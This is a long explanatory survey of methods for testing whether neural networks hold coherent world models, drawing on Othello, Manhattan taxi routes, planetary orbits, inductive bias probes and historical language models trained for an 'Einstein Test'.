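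Asking which unseen cases a network can handle is more precise than asking whether it has a model. Othello-GPT handled boards that no legal game could produce, but rules about lines of discs would work there too. It cannot play on a 10 × 10 board because it has no labels for the extra squares. A fairer test would be to remove from the training data every game with a certain kind of diagonal capture in one corner, while leaving examples of the same capture in the other three. A network that had learned a general rule about lines should still predict the missing capture, while one that had learned each corner separately should not.

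## Testing outputs for a consistent underlying state

Researchers can test a finished network by checking whether its outputs are consistent with each other, which avoids the retraining needed to leave one kind of capture out of Othello-GPT's training data. If a network keeps track of a state, its predictions should depend only on that state, however the game or journey reached it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two scores in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The more common check is whether each predicted move is legal, but a system can pass it without keeping track of anything.

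### Legal moves in Connect 4

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only rule is that a full column takes no more discs. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, would seem to have learned this rule if the board were tall enough. With 1,000 rows, more than 99 per cent of the possible positions have no full column, so any choice is legal.

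Different boards can also allow the same long sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues describe two boards that share about 8.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> legal sequences of 29 moves, although they can be distinguished by a well-chosen sequence of only four.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal history, it also allows exactly the legal sequences. A perfect record on next moves would therefore be much better evidence of a consistent underlying state than a nearly perfect one, which guarantees very little.

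### Five positions on a line

A finite automaton describes a world by a finite list of states, a list of moves, and a rule that gives the next state for each legal move. In a simple example, a counter sits on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. It can move left, stay or move right, but it can't move left from 1 or right from 5.

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three moves, so only sequences of more than one move can distinguish them. Moving left twice is legal from 3 but not from 2, and moving right twice is legal from 3 but not from 4.

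The Myhill-Nerode theorem, proved in the late 1950s, generalizes this. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A finite automaton can describe a world if and only if the world's histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore legal from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long.

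Vafa and colleagues base both scores on this theorem. The sequence compression score tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. It is the share of such pairs that pass, averaged over states.

Sequence distinction takes a history *s*₁ that ends in state *q*₁ and a history *s*₂ that ends in a different state *q*₂. Let *B* be the set of continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but become illegal from *q*₂ only at their last move. Let *B*<sub>*m*</sub> be the corresponding set for the network, based on what it allows after *s*₁ and *s*₂. Then

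recall = the share of *B* that the network allows after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂,  
precision = the share of *B*<sub>*m*</sub> that is legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂.

Low recall means that the network misses real differences, and low precision means that it makes false ones.

A network that follows the counter from position 3 could make a single mistake, treating the history "right, left" as ending at 2 instead of 3. It would still allow exactly the right next moves after all nine two-move histories, because positions 2 and 3 allow the same moves, but the compression test would find the mistake.

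| True position | Histories that end there | Pairs that pass the compression test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | No pair to compare |
| 2 | left, stay; stay, left | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | left, right; stay, stay; right, left | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | right, stay; stay, right | 1 of 1 |
| 5 | right, right | No pair to compare |

Two pairs fail because the network allows two moves to the left after "stay, stay" and "left, right" but not after "right, left". The compression score is (1 + ⅓ + 1)/3, or 0.78.

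For distinction, comparing the three histories that end at 3 with the two that end at 2 gives six pairs. The network misses every difference in the two pairs that include "right, left", so recall is 4/6, or 0.67. The mistake also creates false differences. The network allows two moves left after "stay, right", which ends at 4, but not after "right, left", which ends at 3, although two moves left are legal from both positions. Every continuation in *B*<sub>*m*</sub> for these two histories is actually legal after both, so precision for that comparison is zero.

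Neither score is enough alone. A network that allowed every move after every history would score a perfect 1 for compression, because it would treat all histories alike, but its distinction recall would be 0.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the scores to networks trained on taxi directions. They used the start and end points of real Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014, along with a street map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "north" or "south-west", and an end marker. The networks had the same design as the 2019 language model GPT-2 and were not given the map.

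One network learned from the shortest route for each ride, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three produced legal routes for at least 96 per cent of start and destination pairs that were not in their training data. The shortest-path network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

| | Shortest paths | Simulated traffic | Random walks |
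|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Top prediction is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Random detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
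| Random detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Random detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Random detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The researchers tested detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. A driver with a street map could cope with this, but the two networks trained on efficient routes soon failed. The random-walk network still completed 97 per cent of rides when detours replaced half its turns, and 51 per cent when the least likely legal turn replaced 75 per cent of them. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* therefore overstates the result when it reports that detours made all the navigation networks fail.

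The researchers also used 6,400 rides generated by the random-walk network to draw the map that its directions implied. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a ride made an impossible turn, the algorithm added the street that let the ride continue legally for longest. The map had a street labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, the researchers changed turns at random in correct rides, matching the network's error rate, and got a map much closer to the real one. The network's errors were therefore not random, but they could still have been slips that happened in particular circumstances.

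The compression score of 0.50 also sounds worse than it is. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history and failed the pair if the network gave any turn in them a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other. With 50 turns in each continuation, 1,500 turns would have to pass. If the network had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each turn, a pair would pass only about 22 per cent of the time.

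### Othello games and seating puzzles

Training data also mattered greatly in Othello. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. Replacing 1 per cent of this second network's moves with random legal ones left only 66 per cent of its games legal. Vafa told MIT that random players show the full range of possible moves, including bad ones champions would avoid.

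Othello-GPT can score high even though it uses many local rules, because the scores depend only on its outputs. The compression test may also have been fairly easy. It used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and random games rarely reach the same board after the opening.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. The state was the set of arrangements that the statements so far allowed. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best score among the eight models was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

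### A network that loses its place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the activations of the random-walk taxi network. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They then edited the activations to move the encoded position to another intersection. In 200 test cases, the network chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination 93 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent without the edit and 8 per cent when they used a random intersection instead.

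In their account, the network makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position on this map. It represents about 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the right intersection is weak, noise can make a wrong one stronger. This happens most often late in a ride that is still far from its destination. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 still to go made up only 0.1 per cent of rides like those in training but 5.4 per cent of rides like those behind the reconstructed map, and 57 per cent of the illegal turns happened in these states.

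When a network mistakes one intersection for another, its next turn is often still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. This resembles confusing positions 2 and 3 on the line, and it helps explain how a network can lose its place while still making nearly all legal turns.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In all 146, the activations at the end of both histories encoded the right intersection, so the failures arose later, in the continuations. To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-move histories fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations at most four moves away and 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away.

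This is strong evidence that a network can fail the compression test even when it correctly represents two histories as leading to the same place. The outputs are still inconsistent, and a good internal map doesn't help a passenger who receives an impossible direction. Losing track of position may also not fully explain the failures. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, though a more precise edit might have raised it further.

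Both their outputs and their activations suggest that the two networks trained on efficient routes lack a good map. An activation probe correctly predicted the next intersection after a legal move 89 per cent of the time for the random-walk network, but only 24 per cent for the shortest-path network and 12 per cent for the one trained with simulated traffic.

High compression scores can also mislead, because a network can produce the same wrong continuations for two histories. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller network during training and found that it scored 0.40 when fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets.

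### Training for a consistent state

More training on the same random walks improves the scores. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) made six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary training then gave a compression score of 0.65, and with random detours at 75 per cent of turns, 85 per cent of rides were valid.

Training the network to also predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next turn raised compression to 0.71 and valid rides with detours to 95 per cent. An ordinary network of this design can use every earlier turn for each prediction, so its training does little to encourage it to summarise the ride as a position. The added task encourages that summary.

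However, a model can also merge histories that it should keep separate. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the link from A to D, a step that never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. Their remedy ties predictions about later steps to the model's actual activations at those steps. In experiments with street networks and taxi rides, this reduced illegal shortcuts and made the models more robust to detours.

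### Thresholds and known rules

A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so the test needs a threshold above which a move counts as allowed. Lowering the threshold from 10 per cent to one in a million raised the random-walk taxi network's compression score from 0.16 to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because almost every move then counted as allowed. At one in 10,000, the same network scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall, which is much more favourable than the main results. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no network had recovered the map at any threshold, which is right if recovery means perfect scores.

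Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by considering only each network's top-ranked move. They trained 24 networks on chess games and had an opponent try to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent's strongest strategy was to play whichever legal move led the network to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The networks trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but the opponent provoked illegal replies from all 24 networks.

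One of the most robust networks had learned from 16 million human games. This strategy succeeded against it in just under 40 per cent of games that began with moves from the training data, and in 86 per cent of those that began with 60 random moves. The standard is severe, because one illegal move in any number of games is enough to fail it. The size of the increase is more informative than the failure itself, because the rules of chess are the same in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones.

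All these tests require knowing the true rules, because the rules determine which histories end in the same state. That is possible for streets and board games but not for most of what people write about. Balogh and Jelasity's method covers worlds that no finite automaton can describe, as long as someone can check whether a move is legal. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds with chance and hidden facts. It treats histories as equivalent if agents with limited memory could not tell them apart by what happens next.

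A network may also be incoherent only in situations that rarely arise in use. Vafa and colleagues chose intersections and destinations at random, including combinations that passengers rarely need. Li and colleagues would accept that such a network has a local world model. They mention a language model that tracked the results of actions described in one narrow setting, without evidence that it did so elsewhere. A taxi company might reasonably accept a network that was reliable on its customers' usual routes, but road closures would soon take some customers into unusual states.

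### Tracking the state in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests often ask a language model for the state directly. *Grid-Bench* (2026) describes a small world and a series of events, then asks for the complete final state. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95 per cent of the time after one event and 13 per cent after 64. A 3 per cent chance of spoiling the answer at each event would be enough to cause this fall. More revealingly, every model sometimes got the state wrong after the first part of a series but right after a longer part of the same series. Since each question was separate, the model had evidently not built the second answer on the first.

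Some models predict the visible result of an action more accurately than the resulting state. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gives a model a state, an action and the program code for that action, and tests whether it can produce both the message a user would see and the new state. For actions that changed the state, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning got the message right 75.7 per cent of the time but the state right only 22.7 per cent of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly on both, and slightly worse on the messages.

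Another approach is to try plans made in a simulated environment in the real one. *From Word to World* (2025) did this in four text environments. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed every task, both in the environment itself and in a language model's simulation of it. When the researchers replayed its actions from the simulation in the real environment, only 76 per cent of the tasks succeeded, so some of those actions had worked only because the simulation differed from the environment.

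### Exploring an unfamiliar world

A system that can answer questions about a world described to it may be unable to work out how a new one behaves. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called WorldTest to test this second ability. A person or program first explores an environment without a time limit or reward, and with a button that resets everything. They then face a task in the same environment or a modified version, and are scored only on their behaviour in that task. The experimenters need to know the environment's rules, but they do not need a threshold or access to the system's probabilities.

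They applied the procedure in AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of simple games. In 17 of them, chance affects what happens. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- **Prediction.** Part of a recorded sequence is hidden, and the player picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes during play, and the player has to report when. Late answers earn partial credit, and answers before the change earn none.
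- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Change detection resembles the Myhill-Nerode tests because the player has to recognise an outcome the old rules did not allow.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. People scored higher on all three kinds of task. But the comparison favours them, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, roughly the fourth best, while each model had one attempt.

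The differences in how people and the models explored are more informative. People reset every environment at least once, but Claude never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does to check a result. The models did this much less. Their written reasoning also showed them noticing that new observations contradicted a rule they had inferred, but keeping the rule anyway. Warrier and colleagues think these habits help explain the gap in scores but acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. One way to test for one would be to make the models reset and repeat their actions, then see whether their scores improved.

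These five models are no longer current. *ExplorationBench* (2026) puts newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, into invented worlds where they choose their own experiments, and tests them on unseen tasks after exploration ends.

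## Testing what a system learns from a new task

Someone who knows how a world works can often answer a new kind of question about it after seeing a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues use this idea to test neural networks. They train a network to predict sequences from some world, then fine-tune it (train it briefly) on a small amount of data from a new task. The new data leave many answers undetermined, so the answers the network gives in those cases reveal its inductive bias. If the network has a model of the world, those answers should tend to depend on the world's state.

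The 2024 scores, by contrast, assess a network's finished predictions on the task it was trained for.

### Respecting and distinguishing states

Let φ(*x*) be the state that an input *x* leads to, and let *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) be the network's answer for *x* after fine-tuning on a small data set *D*. If all answers are 0 or 1, two scores are enough:

R-IB = P(*m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)),  
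D-IB = 1 − P(*m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)).

The probabilities cover many pairs of inputs and many data sets. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is high if inputs that lead to the same state get the same answer. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is high if inputs that lead to different states often get different answers.

One example is the counter that starts in the middle of a line of five positions. Two of its histories, "left, stay" and "stay, left", end at position 2, while "stay, stay" and "right, left" end at position 3. The new task is to learn an arbitrary label for each position. In each round, the learner gets a label *a* for "left, stay" and a label *b* for "right, left", where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1 at random, and then labels all four histories. The table shows three learners that generalise in different ways.

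| The learner gives the same label to histories with the same | left, stay | stay, left | stay, stay | right, left | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | *a* | *a* | *b* | *b* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last move | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Legal next moves | *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* | 1 | 0 |

The first learner has the right model, but its D-IB is only 0.5 because two random labels agree half the time. The researchers therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The third learner merges the two positions because both allow the same moves. A learner that answered by coin toss would get the best possible D-IB but a poor R-IB, so neither score means much alone.

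The inductive bias probe tests which states a network relies on when it learns a new task, unlike probes that read activations. The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so the format of the states doesn't matter. Someone still has to propose the states and choose the new tasks.

### Accurate orbits and poor forces

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 17th century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predicted where planets would be but did not explain why. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation did, and it also applied to tides and cannon balls. It gives the force between two bodies as

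*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa describes Newton's contribution as ideas that could "generalize to new tasks".

To test whether a network would make the same step, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

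Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a weighted sum of these quantities, and fine-tuned the network separately on each. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical states.

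They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. When they fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. Each sample produced a different meaningless law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

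The force task depends on the planet's mass, *m*₂, which the positions can't reveal because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on it. So the researchers included two true force values from every test system. If the force is 8 units at distance 1, it must be 2 units at distance 2, whatever the masses are. The network therefore needed only the inverse-square rule, but it still failed. In another version, both bodies had masses in the same range and both moved noticeably. The search then produced *F* ∝ *m*₁/e<sup>*r*</sup>, which at least falls with distance.

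The paper's claim that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample is harder to accept. The researchers drew the five samples at random from the same test set, so the network had no information about which sample a planet would end up in. More likely, no short formula describes the network's force predictions, and the search fitted chance patterns that differed between samples. The network still failed to apply Newton's law, but the different formulas aren't evidence that it contains five separate laws.

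In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the path of a planet and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining 440 points were poor. Newton's law appears many times in these models' training data, so the difficulty may have been recognising that it applied, or calculating hundreds of values. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

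### Boards with the same legal moves

The researchers used Othello to test a transformer and four network designs that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. They gave each board an arbitrary label and fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled examples, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. They compared networks that had already learned to predict moves with untrained networks that had random weights. The last column of the table shows accuracy on a more natural new task, judging whether black or white has more discs.

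| Network | Respecting state: untrained, trained | Distinguishing state: untrained, trained | Which colour has more discs: untrained, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 | 75.5%, 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 | 78.6%, 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 | 75.4%, 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 | 81.6%, 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 | 82.1%, 97.0% |

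Learning to predict moves made four of the five networks better at respecting state but made all five worse at distinguishing it. Some of that loss is harmless, since the untrained recurrent network scored 0.99 on distinguishing state mostly because its answers were close to random. The transformer, however, got worse at distinguishing boards and no better at respecting them.

The networks tended to merge boards that have the same legal next moves. For pairs of different boards that allow the same moves, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for other pairs. All five networks showed a difference in the same direction, and they also did when the researchers trained them on a counter moving along a line. The researchers then fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when a network got some discs wrong, the board it produced often had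 exactly the right set of legal moves.

This bias makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction now, although later moves may differ, so for that one prediction their task distance, in Dalla Riva's sense, is zero. Linear probes have shown that Othello-GPT's activations contain nearly the whole board. A network can hold that information and still generalise from coarser information when it has only a few examples of a new task.

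But the last column of the table shows that every network was better at comparing the numbers of discs after learning to predict moves, and the transformer improved by 20 percentage points. Training had evidently taught it a lot about the board that it could reuse. A test with arbitrary labels may fail to detect this. Expecting similar boards to have similar answers is sensible when counting discs, but a learner that does so will tend to treat two boards that differ by one disc as the same, which counts against it in the test. The test boards were also a narrow selection, taken from 210 orderings of opening moves that all lead to the same position.

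The paper reports that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on natural tasks, but its published scores do not clearly support this. It suggests combining the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). Of the five trained networks, the simple recurrent network has the highest ratio, about 3.1, but did worst on all three natural tasks. The scores are useful for showing which inputs a network treats alike, but are a less certain guide to how well it will learn something new.

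### How a change of inputs brought back gravity

The failure with orbits might come from transformers in general or from the way this one received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. The 2025 network received each coordinate as a token, a symbol with its own list of adjustable numbers, instead of as an ordinary number. The researchers had divided each coordinate's range, 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The lists started out random, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

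Training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its list of numbers, and the *R*² was about 0.86. Over a range that wide, the typical error is about 11 times the Earth's distance from the sun, which is further than Saturn. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network couldn't calculate gravity from positions this imprecise, but it predicted orbits very accurately, so it probably held positions more precisely in some form that a linear probe misses. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be nonlinear.

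One remedy is to use fewer bins. In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, the probe's remaining error, 1 − *R*², was roughly proportional to *V*<sup>1.33</sup>/*D*<sup>1.15</sup>, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the amount of data. Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data.

The other remedy is to feed in the coordinates as continuous numbers. The 2025 researchers had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues think accumulated errors were the reason. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, continuous inputs gave better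 predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

Even then, the network did not compute gravity accurately until the researchers shortened its context, the number of past positions it could use at once. With a context of two positions, linear probes could read the force from the activations with an *R*² of about 0.999, and the parameters of the planet's ellipse, such as its length and width, with an *R*² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the *R*² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse parameters. The short-context network thus represented the orbit more as Newton did, through force, while the long-context network represented it more as Kepler did, through the shape of the ellipse.

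A standard approximation shows why two positions encourage the network to calculate forces. If **r**(*t*) is the planet's position relative to the sun, *M* is the sun's mass and Δ*t* is a short time step, then

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)Δ*t*²/|**r**(*t*)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with *GM* = 1, a time step of 0.2 bends the path by 0.04. A network that sees only two positions has too little of the path to fit an ellipse, so it has to work out something like this last term.

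The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions than the two-position network. It can fit a curve to all the positions and continue it, and fitting many points averages out much of the error in individual positions. If two positions 0.2 time units apart each have a typical error of 0.01, the planet's estimated speed will be off by about 0.07, or 7 per cent on that circular orbit.

So the more accurate predictor had the less fundamental model. A developer who chose between the two networks by their prediction errors would have kept the one that learned Kepler's ellipses over the one that learned Newton's forces. The ellipse is a real regularity, because a single planet around a single star does follow one, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if something disturbed the planet.

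An intervention could distinguish the two networks. Suppose a comet hits the planet and changes its velocity. The two-position network would need only two new positions to predict the new orbit, while a network that fits an ellipse to every position in its input would include positions from before the collision and produce the wrong curve. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would do better in unfamiliar conditions.

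The force may be easy to read from the Newtonian network's activations even if the network never used it as a separate quantity. The approximation can be rearranged to give the force from three successive positions, so activations that hold the two inputs and the prediction also hold the information needed to calculate it. The pendulum's speed raised the same problem. Editing the force in the activations, as researchers edited Othello-GPT's board, would be a stronger test.

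The simulations were also simpler because every star had the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the next one. In the 2025 data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so the same two positions could lead to different orbits. A network would need at least a third position to estimate the star's pull.

The two papers also used different tests, so the second doesn't overturn the first. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network does with a little new data, while Liu and colleagues tested what a probe can read from its activations. The obvious next step is to run the inductive bias probe on Liu's two networks. If the network with the short context learned the force law from a few examples and the one with the long context did not, both tests would point to the same difference. For now, the later paper gives good reason to attribute the 2025 failure to the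 network's inputs and context as well as to the prediction task itself. Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already recovered the law of gravity in 2023 with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in, but Liu's changes assume much less about physics.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

The most demanding test of this kind would ask a system for a theory that nobody had found when its training data ended. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested such a test in February 2026. Engineers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, calls this the Einstein Test and reports that Hassabis proposes it as a test of human-level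 general intelligence.

Good prediction would not be enough to pass, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the data. One exception was Mercury, whose orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016 would fit this number, but the change didn't explain it. General relativity accounts for Mercury without this adjustment. It also predicts that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value Einstein had calculated in 1911, and astronomers confirmed the bending in 1919. A system that derived the figures for both Mercury and starlight from the same principles would have done far more than Hall did.

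Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could plausibly do the deductive work if someone supplied the starting assumptions of Einstein's theory, but is "structurally incapable" of finding them. He thinks finding them takes abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Einstein had too few observations for induction, which generalises from many cases, and deduction draws conclusions from premises, so it can't supply a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy suggests that models with a physically consistent simulation of the world might be capable of abduction.

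The argument is right that general relativity differs from most benchmark problems, but it doesn't show that the limit is structural. A network trained by induction might still learn to propose hypotheses, just as it learns to write proofs, and experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

Several groups have built language models from old texts, but the models are small. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one on pre-1900 texts and gave it evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also described Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which links acceleration to gravity. 张 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning.

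Hla's model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that was trained first on 22 billion tokens of old text, then on further physics texts, and finally by reinforcement learning to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. The added training makes success more likely but also harder to interpret. If the people who assign rewards know the modern answer, or the programs that assign them have access to it, the rewards can pass on hints about it.

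Talkie is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. According to *Introducing talkie*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. 张 describes an attempt by Nick Levine and colleagues to predict later scientific results using a model with a 1930 cutoff. The model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, probably because some of its training documents were misdated. For example, a later edition of a book may be filed under the original's year but include a new preface with later information.

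Builders also have to watch for less obvious leaks. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that Talkie's makers avoided using modern AI systems to convert scanned pages to text, because such systems can insert present-day facts. The paper also warns that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date does not work reliably.

TypewriterLM, a model with about 7 billion parameters, has the cutoff closest to Hassabis's date, 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how many bits per byte the model needs to encode text from before and after that cutoff. The basic version needed 1.235 for earlier text and 1.604 for later text, or 30 per cent more. This is consistent with the model knowing little about later events, but changes in style and vocabulary would also raise the figure. A single leaked physics paper could ruin the test, yet it would barely change this average.

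Changing the names in a historical case does not reliably hide it from a modern model either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which theory in each pair reinterprets the existing evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names but only 48 per cent with the names replaced, which is no better than guessing. The exception was the relativity pair, which it got right every time because it could recognise the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²) whatever the symbols were called. The study covered only five cases and one fairly small model, but it shows how easily a model's memory of a theory can be mistaken for scientific judgement.

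The strongest systems of late 2026 do far more than these historical models. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI helped produce within ten days in November, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate theory of quantum gravity. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. In May, an AI result refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the 2025 orbit study, told reporters that this result was a real conceptual advance because it introduced new abstractions, though it built on ideas already in the literature.

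These achievements make it hard to treat the failures of small historical models as evidence of a limit on AI. But they don't count as passing the 1911 test, because the systems were trained on modern science. A system as capable as today's best but trained only on text from before 1911 may be difficult to build, since far less of that text survives than modern models learn from. If it failed the test, the cause might be too little text rather than an inability to form new theories.

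Invented physics would avoid both problems. Researchers could simulate planets under a made-up law of gravity, give a current system some observations, and ask it about a kind of event missing from those observations, such as a collision. The answer would not be in any book, and the system could keep all its modern skills. But the system would already have learned to look for a force law, whereas Einstein's theory replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time.

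## Whether agreement between networks shows they have found the world's structure

Most tests of a world model require a known right answer, such as the streets of Manhattan or the law of gravity. When nobody knows the answer, researchers can still compare networks with one another. If networks that learned in different ways organise the world alike, this can look like evidence that they have found its real structure.

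### The Platonic representation hypothesis

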